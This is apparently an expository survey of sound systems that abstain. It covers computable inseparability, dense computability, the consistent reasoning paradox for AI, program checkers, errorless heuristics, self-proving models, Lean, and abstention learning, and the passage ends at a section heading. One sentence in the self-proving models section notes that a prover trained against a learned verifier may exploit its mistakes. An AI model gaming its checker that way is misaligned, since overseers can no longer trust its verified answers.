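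Imamura's theorem follows in a few lines.

1. Suppose a program F always stops with Yes, No or Abstain, and answers Yes on all of A and No on all of B.
2. Let S be the set of items on which F answers Yes. It is decidable, because anyone can run F and look at the output.
3. S contains all of A and nothing from B, so it separates them.
4. If A and B are computably inseparable, this is impossible, so F does not exist.

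His main example is arithmetic, where A is the set of sentences that Peano arithmetic can prove and B is the set it can refute by proving their negations. If arithmetic is consistent, no sentence is in both sets. The sets are also inseparable. When a program outputs 1 on its own text, arithmetic can prove that it does, and when a program outputs 0 on its own text, arithmetic can refute the claim that it outputs 1. A method for separating A from B would therefore also separate the two sets of programs above.

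This limit goes beyond Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because it holds even when the system may abstain on every sentence that arithmetic leaves open and has to answer only those that have a proof or a refutation. A program that searched through all proofs would eventually answer all of those correctly, but it would search forever on an open sentence. No program can stop on every open sentence without also giving up on, or getting wrong, some that have a proof or refutation. Imamura describes more complex pairs of sets for which even a program allowed to run forever cannot give all the right answers.

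The obstacle disappears in decidable theories, such as Presburger arithmetic or the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. But Xu and colleagues cite a 1974 result that the number of steps needed to decide a sentence of Presburger arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially with the sentence's length. A sound system with a realistic time limit would therefore have to abstain on some decidable questions too.

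### Why no sound system is best

Suppose a system F answers questions about whether programs halt, always stops, and never gives a wrong answer. F must abstain on infinitely many programs that do halt. If it abstained on only finitely many, we could add those to the programs on which it answers Yes and get a decidable set of all the programs that halt, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable.

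A designer can therefore improve F. Whenever F abstains, the new system runs the program for a fixed number of steps and answers Yes if the program stops. With enough steps, the new system answers at least one more question than F and remains sound. It still abstains on some questions, and a longer run would reduce their number, so no sound system has the greatest possible coverage.

F also abstains on infinitely many programs that never halt, since a programmer can make endless variants of a program that does the opposite of F's verdict by adding comments.

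### Almost all questions

Even if a program leaves infinitely many questions unanswered, they may be a tiny share of all questions. Mathematicians measure this share by putting the questions in order and looking at the first n as n grows. A program handles *almost all* questions if the share it handles approaches 100%. *Dense Computability, Upper Cones, and Minimal Pairs* (Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch, 2018) compares several kinds of program that do this, three of which differ in what they do on the remaining questions.

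| Kind of computability | Almost all questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Right answer | The program runs forever |
| Coarse | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| Signalled | Right answer | "I don't know" |

The signalled kind, which Astor and colleagues call *effective dense computability*, describes a sound system that always stops and has nearly full coverage. They trace the idea to Meyer, who asked what fraction of logical sentences a mechanical theorem prover can correctly classify as valid or invalid. Researchers studied the idea briefly in the 1970s and then apparently forgot it.

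Some undecidable problems are easy in this sense. *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2016) gives the example of a word puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Given a list of pairs of words, the player chooses a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined together spell the same thing as the second words. For example, (a, ab) followed by (ba, a) is a solution because both sides spell "aba".

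In any solution, one word in the first pair chosen must begin with the other. A program can therefore answer "no solution" if no pair in the puzzle has this property, and "I don't know" otherwise. For random puzzles with up to 20 pairs of words, each up to 20 letters long in a two-letter alphabet, it abstains less than 0.1% of the time. But it abstains on every puzzle that has a solution. Meyer had a similar reservation. The hope for theorem proving concerned "interesting" sentences, but he set that qualification aside to pose his question.

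In other cases, a system can easily answer every time but has no hope of answering without errors. Bienvenu and colleagues use compressible strings, meaning strings of 0s and 1s that some program less than half as long can print. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2⁵⁰ programs shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of these strings is compressible. A program that always answers "not compressible" is therefore right about almost all strings.

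A sound program can answer "not compressible" only finitely often. If it did so infinitely often, a short program could go through all strings until the sound program certified a very long one as not compressible, and then print it. The short program would be much less than half as long as the string it printed, so the string would be compressible. The sound program can also answer "compressible" when it finds a short enough description, but such strings are very rare. It therefore abstains or runs forever on almost all strings, even though a one-line program that always answers "not compressible" would be right on almost all of them.

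This shows that coarse computability does not imply generic computability. The reverse implication also fails, which is more surprising. A program that is never wrong can't simply be made to guess whenever it has no answer, because there is no general way to tell whether it will run forever or is about to answer. It would have to guess after some time limit, and the limit may come too soon. *Asymptotic Density and the Coarse Computability Bound* (Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues, 2015) proves that the share of errors can still be made as small as one likes. But Jockusch and Schupp report that for some problems, no program that always answers gets the share to approach zero.

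A signalled program can be turned into either of the other two kinds, since its designer can replace "I don't know" with an endless loop or a guess. But a problem can be both generically and coarsely computable without being computable in the signalled sense. Jockusch and Schupp constructed a computably enumerable set that contains almost all numbers but has no decidable subset that does. To decide whether a number belongs to this set, a program can list the set's members and answer Yes if the number appears. It is never wrong and answers almost always. A program that always answers Yes is almost always right. No signalled program can solve this problem, because the numbers for which it answered Yes would form a decidable subset containing almost all numbers.

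Requiring a never-wrong program to always stop only slightly reduces the share of questions it can answer. Astor and colleagues show that if a program is never wrong and answers at least 99% of questions in the long run, then some never-wrong program always stops and answers at least 98.9%, outputting "I don't know" on the rest. The same holds for any other share below 99%.

### How much of the halting problem is easy

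For the halting problem, the share of easy questions depends on the programming language. Hamkins and Miasnikov's procedure settles almost all programs for machines whose tape has a left end. It always stops, so it is an example of signalled computability. As with Post's puzzle, almost all the programs it settles are trivial cases, in which the head soon runs off the tape. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that something similar would happen in C++ if every text that fails to compile counted as a program that does nothing.

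This shortcut doesn't work on a tape without ends, but some cases are still easy. About 13.5% of programs, or 1/e², contain no instruction that leads to halting. A sound system can tell that these programs never stop by reading their instructions.

Bienvenu and colleagues showed that no algorithm handles almost all halting questions in languages with near-shortest programs. They also compared algorithms that may err with sound algorithms, which never err but may leave questions unanswered. If errors are allowed, then for any share of programs above zero, however small, some algorithm fails on no more than that share at infinitely many program lengths. Sound algorithms can do equally well in some of these languages. In others, the share that a sound algorithm leaves unanswered stays above a fixed level at all large lengths, and that level is the same for every sound algorithm.

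The second group consists of languages into which programs from any other language can be translated by adding only a fixed number of symbols. The proof uses, for each string x, a program that searches for a short description of x and halts if it finds one. In these languages the program is only slightly longer than x, so these programs make up a non-vanishing share of all programs. A sound system can answer only a negligible fraction of them, but a system that always guessed "does not halt" would be right about almost all.

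### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, find a related limit in arithmetic problems that look easy. In their main example, a patient called Jen undergoes two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units of a drug per second. The doctor has to choose durations x₁ and x₂ that minimise the total time x₁ + x₂ while delivering a total dose of 1:

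a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ at least 0.

If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the best plan is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. In general, the doctor should use only the faster treatment. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time, so there are infinitely many right answers.

A simple program solves the problem perfectly if the rates are given as ordinary fractions. The difficulty arises when the question describes a rate by a program that, given a number n, prints a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the rate. Many programs can describe the same rate. For example, a program that always prints 1 and a program that prints 1 − 10⁻ⁿ both describe the rate 1.

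No algorithm can decide whether two such programs describe the same number. Suppose a₁ is 1/2, and the program for a₂ runs some program p for n steps. It prints 1/2 if p has not stopped by then, and 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ if p stopped at step k. The two rates are equal exactly when p never stops, so deciding whether they are equal would solve the halting problem.

Bastounis and colleagues call two questions equivalent if they describe the same problem with different programs for the rates. An AI *reasons consistently* if it always stops and, whenever it is right on one question, is also right on every equivalent question. An AI that can abstain may do so on some of the equivalent questions instead. An answer counts as right if it lies within 0.1 of a correct solution. The paradox has five parts.

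A specialised program can solve every problem in a certain collection if each problem has only one wording. Only one problem in the collection has equal rates, so the program can store that problem's wording and its answer. For the others, it calculates the rates more and more precisely until one is clearly larger. If the problem with equal rates is worded differently, the program may run forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.

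According to Part II, a program that always answers and accepts every wording of the same problems gives infinitely many wrong answers. The undecidability of equality does not immediately imply this, because the program need not determine whether the rates are equal. If they are, any division of the dose is right. Bastounis and colleagues therefore describe the problem as strictly easier than the halting problem, and the paradox as a completely different phenomenon from ordinary undecidability.

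For the dosing example, however, the inseparable sets of programs used above give a short proof. Take any program and run it on its own text. If it outputs 1 at step k, let the rates be a₁ = 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ and a₂ = 1/2. If it outputs 0 at step k, let a₁ = 1/2 and a₂ = 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise, let both rates be 1/2. A solver that always answered correctly would choose the first treatment whenever the output was 1 and the second whenever it was 0, so it would separate the two sets, which is impossible. Part II is therefore closely related to Imamura's theorem.

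The errors need not matter to Jen. A program could calculate both rates to 40 binary places and choose whichever looks larger. It would choose wrongly only if the rates were almost identical. If both are at least 1/2, the wrong choice would lengthen her treatment by less than a billionth of a second. The definition above still counts this as an error because it measures how far the plan is from the best plan, not how much worse it is for the patient.

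Part III concerns a separate program that checks the AI's answers. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checker that always stops can judge the AI correctly on every input, even if it has access to a right answer. Suppose the AI recommends only the first treatment, and the checker has a right answer, which is to use only the second. The AI is then right if and only if the two treatments' rates are equal, which the checker has no general way to confirm.

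Making random choices does not help. Suppose a checker tosses coins and gives the right verdict with a probability above 50% on every input. A program could then work through all possible sequences of tosses and add up the probability of each verdict. Only the right verdict's total would eventually pass 50%, so the program would always find the right verdict, which is impossible.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude from this that an AI with human-level general intelligence "cannot be 'almost sure'", meaning that it either knows it is right or is no more than 50% sure. In a talk abstract, Bastounis extends the claim to AI that surpasses human intelligence and states that a system more than 50% sure can rewrite itself to become certain.

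This goes well beyond the theorem. The rewritten checker is right on every input where the original was right more than half the time, but on other inputs it may be wrong or run forever, and it has no general way to tell the two kinds of input apart. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right on every input, so it allows one that is right on 99.9% of the inputs it meets. The theorem's probabilities describe how often a randomised program gives a certain verdict, not how strongly a system believes something. A logical inductor, for example, can assign 95% probability to a mathematical sentence without being able to turn this into certainty.

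By **Part IV**, an AI may give a right answer that nobody can prove right from the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose the programs for the two rates search for a proof that a particular answer to the dosing question is right. If they find one, they raise one of the rates slightly to make that answer wrong. If set theory is consistent, they never find a proof. The rates therefore stay equal and every way of dividing the dose is right, but set theory cannot prove any of them right.

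### Giving up after a set time

Part V describes a sound system for the same problems. The user gives it a question and a number of minutes, M. The system calculates both rates with increasing precision. If it can prove within M minutes that one rate is larger, it gives the answer with the proof. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". For rates of 1/2 and 1/2 + 2⁻²⁰, approximations within 2⁻²³ of the true values are enough to tell which is larger. The system will answer if the rates differ and M is large enough, but it will always abstain if they are equal.

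Bastounis and colleagues define the system's *"I don't know" function*, which equals 1 on questions the system answers when given enough time and 0 on questions where it always abstains. In the dosing example, it equals 1 exactly when the rates differ. No program can compute this function, because doing so would decide whether the rates are equal. A program can only approach it from below, by changing 0 to 1 when it finds a difference. This is why the system needs a time limit. However long the system has run, an "I don't know" may mean that the rates are equal or that the difference is too small to have appeared yet.

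Bastounis and colleagues also give a general necessary and sufficient condition for a sound system to have a given "I don't know" function. If the user can raise the system's time limit, the questions to which the function assigns 1 must form a computably enumerable set, and some algorithm must answer all of them correctly. Without the adjustable limit, that set must be decidable.

A system needs the adjustable limit only if it should eventually answer every question in which the rates differ. A system that always stopped after a million steps would also be sound, but it would never answer some of these questions. When the rates are equal, any plan that delivers the right dose is correct, but the system of Part V still abstains because it cannot determine that they are equal.

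### From unusual inputs to any general AI

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paradox applies to any *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which they mean a computer program on a par with human intelligence. Such a program must pass the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. People usually give the same answer when a problem is reworded, and the questioner can instruct both to do so. The AGI must therefore reason consistently about basic arithmetic. If it always answers, part II implies that it makes errors.

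The theorem depends mostly on the condition that the machine always answers. A person faced with two long programs whose outputs agreed to a thousand digits would probably admit they didn't know whether the programs described the same number. An AGI that imitated people would do the same. Bastounis and colleagues recommend saying "I don't know" and regard it as the way people cope with the paradox. The theorem rules out a machine that always answers and is always right, but a machine doesn't have to do either to pass the Turing test.

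The theorem applies only if there is no limit on the length of the questions. If an AGI accepted only inputs up to some maximum length, it could in principle store all the right answers in a table. Bastounis and colleagues reply that people have no such maximum. A person using a screen with a scrollbar can give the last digit of the string 000…01 however long it is, so an AGI must be able to do so too. But this requires only scrolling to the end, and does not show that a person can reason about a program of any length, as the dosing question requires.

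They also have an argument that works with finite storage. Given the code of an AI that always answers, one can write questions that it gets wrong. Each question contains the AI's code and uses it to make the better treatment differ from the one the AI recommends. In the programming language MATLAB, each question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI itself, and 12 more characters are enough to produce a trillion of them. A computer with room for the AI will therefore usually have room for such a question.

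Bastounis and colleagues expect much shorter questions to suffice in practice, since a question needs to include only the code that handles arithmetic, which should be a small part of an AGI. That would be true of a system with a separate arithmetic module. But in a language model that calculates without outside tools, the same network handles arithmetic and everything else, so the question would have to contain the whole model and would be too long for the model to process.

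They also report that ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude each solved one dosing problem and failed another. The theorem does not explain these failures, because it guarantees errors only on questions roughly as long as the system's own code. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) is more cautious. It adopts the "I don't know" function as a goal for language models but does not apply the theorem to them directly, because it does not claim that they reason consistently in the required sense.

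## Checking an answer compared with finding it

A system that can test its answers with little computation does not have to judge its own competence, because it can produce an answer, test it, and abstain if it fails. No test catches every error on every problem, as the dosing problem of Bastounis and colleagues showed, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take months of computing, while multiplying them to check takes an instant.

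### Multiplying by a random vector

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast check for products of square matrices, which are n-by-n tables of numbers. Suppose a program multiplies two such matrices, A and B, and outputs C. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds's check uses a vector r, with each entry set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. It computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

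A correct product always passes, but a wrong one may also pass, depending on r. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program outputs 51 instead of 50.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
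| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The check catches any wrong product at least half the time. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if Dr is zero in every row. Entry i of Dr is d × rⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Once the other coin flips are fixed, the two possible values of rⱼ give different totals, and at most one of them is zero, so one round misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Twenty rounds with fresh coin flips all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

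This probability comes from the coin tosses, not the mix of inputs, so a distribution shift does not change it. It holds for every wrong product, even one that an adversary chose, provided the adversary could not predict the tosses. A system that multiplied matrices badly but ran this check would release all its right answers and almost none of its wrong ones. By contrast, the language model that Yona and colleagues simulated had only its own confidence to judge by, and it had to withhold many right answers to avoid errors.

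### Using a faulty program to check itself

Freivalds' check looks only at the answer. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced checkers that may also run the suspect program on other inputs. A *program checker* receives a program and an input x. It may toss coins, and it must work in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. It has to meet two conditions:

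- If the program is right on every input, the checker very probably accepts its answer on x.
- If the program is wrong on x, the checker very probably reports an error, whatever the program outputs on other inputs.

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the names of their points. If a program for this problem outputs "same", a checker can use the program to find a matching between the points. It marks a point in one network, then tries marking each point in the other until the program again outputs "same". It keeps both marks and repeats this for the remaining points. It can then verify the complete matching directly. If no point works at some step, or the matching is wrong, the program has made an error somewhere.

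If the program outputs "different", the checker secretly picks one of the two networks by a coin toss, shuffles the names of its points, and has the program compare the shuffled copy with network 1. If the networks differ, a correct program outputs "same" exactly when the checker picked network 1. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no information about which network it came from, so the program's answer matches the coin toss only half the time. Twenty rounds again leave about one chance in a million that the checker misses the error, and the checker doesn't need to know how confident the program is.

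If the program is right on x but wrong on some other input, the definition allows the checker either to accept the answer or to report an error. A system that abstained whenever its checker reported an error could therefore withhold many right answers because of faults on other inputs. An accepted answer is also no evidence that the program is right on any other input.

If a problem already has a fast algorithm, a checker could solve it without using the program, so checking is useful only if it takes less computation than solving. *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, lists harder problems that are checkable, including graph isomorphism and the permanent (a relative of the determinant that is much harder to compute). It also lists the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and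 the hardest that it can solve in exponential time. These problems are checkable because of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. A program that solves one of these problems is powerful enough to act as the prover for its own answers.

For many problems of practical interest, it is an open question whether a program's answers can be checked quickly. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every Yes has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Its hardest members, the *NP-complete* problems, include satisfiability, which asks whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. If a program outputs Yes, a checker can fix the variables one at a time, asking the program after each step whether a solution remains, and then test the resulting solution. A No is harder to check. According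 to *Computational Complexity*, every known way of proving a No to a verifier seems to need a prover that can count solutions, and a program that only detects whether a solution exists may be unable to do that.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, showed that, under an unproved assumption about very long computations, some problems in NP have no checker. Their result does not settle whether satisfiability has one. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that NP-complete problems would be checkable in a broader sense if there were a type of proof that could be false in principle but that no realistic prover could fake.

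### Usually right, or right whenever it answers

Average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs, also distinguishes a system that is usually right from one that signals when it can't give the right answer. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines two kinds of fast algorithm for inputs drawn from a given probability distribution. An *errorless heuristic* outputs either the right answer or "don't know" on every input, and says "don't know" with probability at most some small δ. An *error-prone heuristic* always answers, and is wrong with probability at most δ. These are time-limited counterparts of, respectively, the signalled and coarse programs that Astor and colleagues compared.

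As with those programs, replacing "don't know" with a fixed answer turns an errorless heuristic into an error-prone one. The new algorithm can be wrong only where the old one abstained, so its error probability is at most δ.

A low error rate may not show which answers are wrong. Faragó (2016), in *Roughly Polynomial Time*, gives the example of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. All but an exponentially small share of networks have one, so an algorithm that always outputs Yes is almost always right. But it never examines the network, and its output doesn't show which networks lack such a trip.

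Errorless heuristics can be nearly as empty. Faragó proves that, after a suitable recoding of the inputs, a very broad family of problems, apparently including every natural NP-complete problem, has errorless heuristics that almost never abstain. The proof centres on an artificial problem about strings of 0s and 1s. The answer is Yes if the number of 1s is odd, and No if it is even and the two halves of the string differ. These rules settle every string except those made of one block written twice, which account for fewer than one in 10¹⁵ strings at a length of 100 bits. The heuristic abstains on exactly those strings, and a fast translation carries the result over to the original problem.

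There is a limit to how reliable a fast heuristic can be for an NP-hard problem, which is one at least as hard as every problem in NP. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that if a deterministic polynomial-time heuristic for such a problem gave a wrong answer or "don't know" on only polynomially many inputs of each length, every problem in NP would have a fast exact algorithm. Most researchers think this very unlikely. The limit still permits a minute failure rate, because the number of inputs doubles with each added bit.

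### A checker turns one kind into the other

Hirahara and Santhanam (2022) connected the two open questions in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*. They proved that error-prone heuristics for NP can be efficiently turned into errorless ones if and only if NP-complete problems have checkers that work on average. Such a checker may output "don't know" on a small share of inputs even when the program being checked is perfect. The equivalence holds for conversions and checkers that choose all their questions in advance and may use fixed extra information for each input length.

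A checker can serve as a conversion if it is run with the error-prone heuristic as the program being checked. Suppose the checker makes at most 100 queries for each input, and the heuristic is wrong on at most one in 100,000 of the queries the checker tends to make. Then on at least 99.9% of runs, all the heuristic's answers are right and the checker can work as intended. On the rest, the checker's guarantee still applies, so it outputs the right answer or "don't know", except for a small chance of error from its random choices. The heuristic must be accurate on the checker's queries, which may be quite different from the inputs that users send.

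The opposite direction needs an extra tool because a conversion has to work only when the heuristic is usually right, whereas a checker must handle any program. Hirahara and Santhanam add a tester that first estimates whether the program is usually right, and the checker outputs "don't know" if the program fails this test.

The conversion from error-prone to errorless heuristics is proven for some classes of problems. One class consists of yes-or-no problems in which every answer, Yes or No, has exactly one short certificate that a program can check quickly. If all these problems have efficient error-prone heuristics, they all have efficient errorless ones. The errorless heuristic looks for the certificate and outputs "don't know" if what it finds is invalid. This approach fails for NP in general because an answer of No has no known short certificate.

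Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, show that the difference between errorless and error-prone heuristics can matter for cryptography. They study the problem of measuring how concisely a program can describe a string, with a penalty for slow programs. This problem is hard for errorless heuristics if and only if some problems that take exponential time have no fast randomised algorithm, which researchers widely believe. It is hard for error-prone heuristics if and only if a form of *one-way function* exists, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptography depends on such functions, so a proof that the two kinds of hardness coincide for this problem would base cryptography on the much weaker assumption about exponential-time problems.

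Progress in 2026 has been on a related question. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP near the bottom. They ask whether errorless heuristics for all its problems would yield fast algorithms that are right on every input, and prove that this is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of short programs. Another of their results holds for both errorless and error-prone algorithms, but they prove the two versions separately, so it gives no way to convert one kind of algorithm into the other. They also used GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.0 to check their proofs, but a language model is itself an error-prone checker because it can overlook a mistake.

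### Training a model to prove its answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) use interactive proofs to train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. A *self-proving* model succeeds at both with high probability on inputs from a given distribution. The verifier's guarantee is stronger because it covers every input and every model. Whatever the model does, the verifier has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer.

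The test case was the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 21 and 15, the model should output 3, along with two multipliers, −2 and 3. The verifier checks that 3 divides both numbers and that −2 × 21 + 3 × 15 = 3. Any number that divides both 21 and 15 must also divide this sum, which is 3, so no common divisor is larger than 3.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. The model can imitate records of successful exchanges with the verifier, or it can generate its own and learn from those the verifier accepts. A distribution shift may make such a model fail more often, but the failures will be rejected proofs instead of confident errors. Coverage falls, however, because the model may have the right answer and still fail to prove it. The method also requires a verifier known to be sound. If the verifier is another trained model, the prover may learn to exploit its mistakes.

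### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a general-purpose verifier for proofs. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program mechanically checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, even if the proof is too long for any referee to read. The result does not depend on the confidence of the system that wrote the proof or its record on earlier problems.

Such a check also avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to self-trust, because Lean checks each proof individually. Users still have to trust Lean's axioms and its proof checker, but the checker is far smaller than a language model and does not change between proofs.

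Lean rejects a proof with a sign error if the error makes a step invalid. When a proof is written only in ordinary language, readers have to find such errors themselves. The number of mistakes they have found is not an estimate of the error rate, because it leaves out those nobody has noticed.

Lean checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. A careless translation can turn a hard conjecture into an easy or irrelevant one. In Lean's standard library, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true whatever it concludes. The danger is small for a famous conjecture whose formal statement takes only a few lines, because experts can compare those lines, and the definitions behind them, with the original. A model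 that invents a theorem, translates it into Lean and proves it may still have mistranslated it. No program can rule that out in general, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads or in ordinary language.

Many tasks have no checker. A doctor may learn only months later whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out. A summary can leave out the one fact that mattered to its reader, and detecting the omission may take as much work as reading the original. Software can be partly checked. Tests can expose a fault in a program, but a program that passes them may still fail on an untested input. An AI system that writes both the program and its tests may overlook the same case in each.

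## Learning from examples when to abstain

When a task has no checker, a system can still learn from examples with known answers when to abstain. The basic method is to keep every rule that fits the examples so far (the *version space*), answer where all these rules agree, and abstain where they differ (the *disagreement region*). Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied learning with no errors and few abstentions in 1988, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed in 2010 what share of inputs this method answers.

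### Answering where all the rules agree

Suppose a machine part works up to some unknown temperature and fails above it. In tests, the part works at 20, 35 and 40 degrees and fails at 70 and 90. Every limit between 40 and 70 degrees fits these results, so a system that learns from them answers "works" up to 40 degrees, answers "fails" from 70, and abstains in between. With n test temperatures drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, this gap covers on average at most 2/(n + 1) of the range. For 99 tests, the average is at most 2%.

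The method is sound if the true rule is among the candidates. The system can discover that this assumption is false, but it cannot confirm that it is true. If the part failed at 50 degrees but worked at 60, for example, no limit would fit the results. But if the part also fails in severe frost, the system will answer "works" at −30 degrees, and none of the five tests contradicts it. This is a form of unawareness. No candidate rule allows for failure in the cold, so the candidates all agree and the system does not abstain.

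Coverage can also fall to almost zero. Suppose instead that the part works at all temperatures except within one band, which may be anywhere and of any width, and that it has worked in every test. Any untested temperature could lie in the band, so the system must abstain at every new temperature, even after a million tests, although always answering "works" would rarely be wrong. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this method can abstain on every new input even without distribution shift. According to *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), Kivinen proved in 1990 that the number of examples needed to meet Rivest and Sloan's requirement grows exponentially even for rules shaped like rectangles, such as "works if the temperature and the pressure each lie within certain limits".

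### "Knows what it knows"

In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a model of learning called *knows what it knows*. Questions arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. The learner answers or abstains, and it sees the right answer only after abstaining. With high probability, it must never give a wrong answer and must keep the number of abstentions below a bound that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The model again assumes that the true rule is among the candidates.

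If the learner has a finite list of N candidate rules, it can use the agreement method. After each abstention it sees the correct answer, which rules out at least one candidate, so it abstains at most N − 1 times. For some infinite lists, the number of abstentions is also limited. Suppose a shop charges a fixed price for each apple and each pear, and the learner has to state what each basket costs. It abstains on two baskets and learns that two apples and a pear cost 5, while one of each costs 3. An apple therefore costs 2 and a pear costs 1, so the learner can price every other basket. With n kinds of goods, it abstains at most n times.

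In other problems, a learner that must never err may have to abstain far more often than an ordinary learner errs. Suppose exactly one of 2ⁿ codes opens a lock, and the learner has to judge whether each code it receives is the right one. An ordinary learner can answer No until it is wrong, so it errs at most once. A learner that must never err may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, because any code it has not yet seen could be the right one until only one is left. For 20-bit codes, that is 1,048,575 abstentions. Balsubramani notes that an ordinary learner never has to make more mistakes than the number of times a never-wrong learner abstains, because it can guess whenever the other would abstain.

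Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum proposed a compromise in 2010 that permits a few mistakes. Suppose the learner has 2²⁰ candidate rules and may err once. For each question, it gives the majority answer of the remaining rules if at most 1,024 of them disagree, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates more than 1,024 rules, so there are fewer than 1,024 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake eliminates the majority and leaves at most 1,024 rules. After that, the learner answers only when all the remaining rules agree, so it abstains at most 1,023 more times. In general, a learner that has N candidate rules and may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

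| Mistakes permitted | Most abstentions with 2²⁰ candidate rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |

In the lock example, a learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to abstain. For any code, only one rule gives the answer Yes, so the learner can answer No until it is wrong, and then it knows the correct code. Allowing mistakes requires more feedback, however, because the learner must see the right answer after every question, not only after abstaining.

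The assumption that the candidate rules include the true one is still essential. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible strategy for any list of rules that meets it. They also showed that if the truth can differ from the closest rule on up to l inputs, then for some finite lists, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least l mistakes.

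Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, drop the assumption by letting the rules themselves abstain. Their example is a small device that answers easy questions and sends hard ones to a large model on a server. The device learns the right answer only when it uses the server. If its remaining rules disagree, it usually answers anyway, but with a small fixed probability it sends the question to the server and discards every rule that gave a wrong answer. These random checks catch a bad rule before it causes many errors.

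The designer chooses a number μ between 0 and 1. Over T questions, the device then makes roughly T^μ mistakes and abstains at most about T^(1−μ) more times than the best rule on its list that never errs. At μ = 1/2 and a million questions, both numbers are about 1,000 times a factor that depends on the number of rules. The list always contains a rule that never errs, because it includes one that always abstains. If that is the only such rule, the limit on abstentions allows the device to abstain on every question. The guarantee also assumes that the server is always right, which the device cannot check.

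### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* instead allows a fixed rate of error and attaches to each prediction a range wide enough to achieve that rate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version, using the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. For ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time, the steps could be as follows.

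1. Train any model on some of the past patients.
2. Use it to predict the results of 99 other past patients, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say 6 units.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6 units.

The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This holds for any model, although a poor one makes the ranges wider.

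The method assumes that the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The system can partly check this by comparing new patients' ages and symptoms with those of earlier ones. But if patients begin to respond differently to the drug, the system can detect the change only after it learns their results.

Statisticians call the share of ranges that contain the true value "coverage", which is different from the share of questions a system answers. A classifier can use the same method to produce a set of possible labels, and abstain unless the set has exactly one member. The 90% hit rate then applies to all the sets, including those for which the classifier abstains. If it answers on only a fifth of inputs, the 10% of sets that miss the true label may all fall within that fifth, and half of its answers could be wrong.

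### A guarantee for each individual

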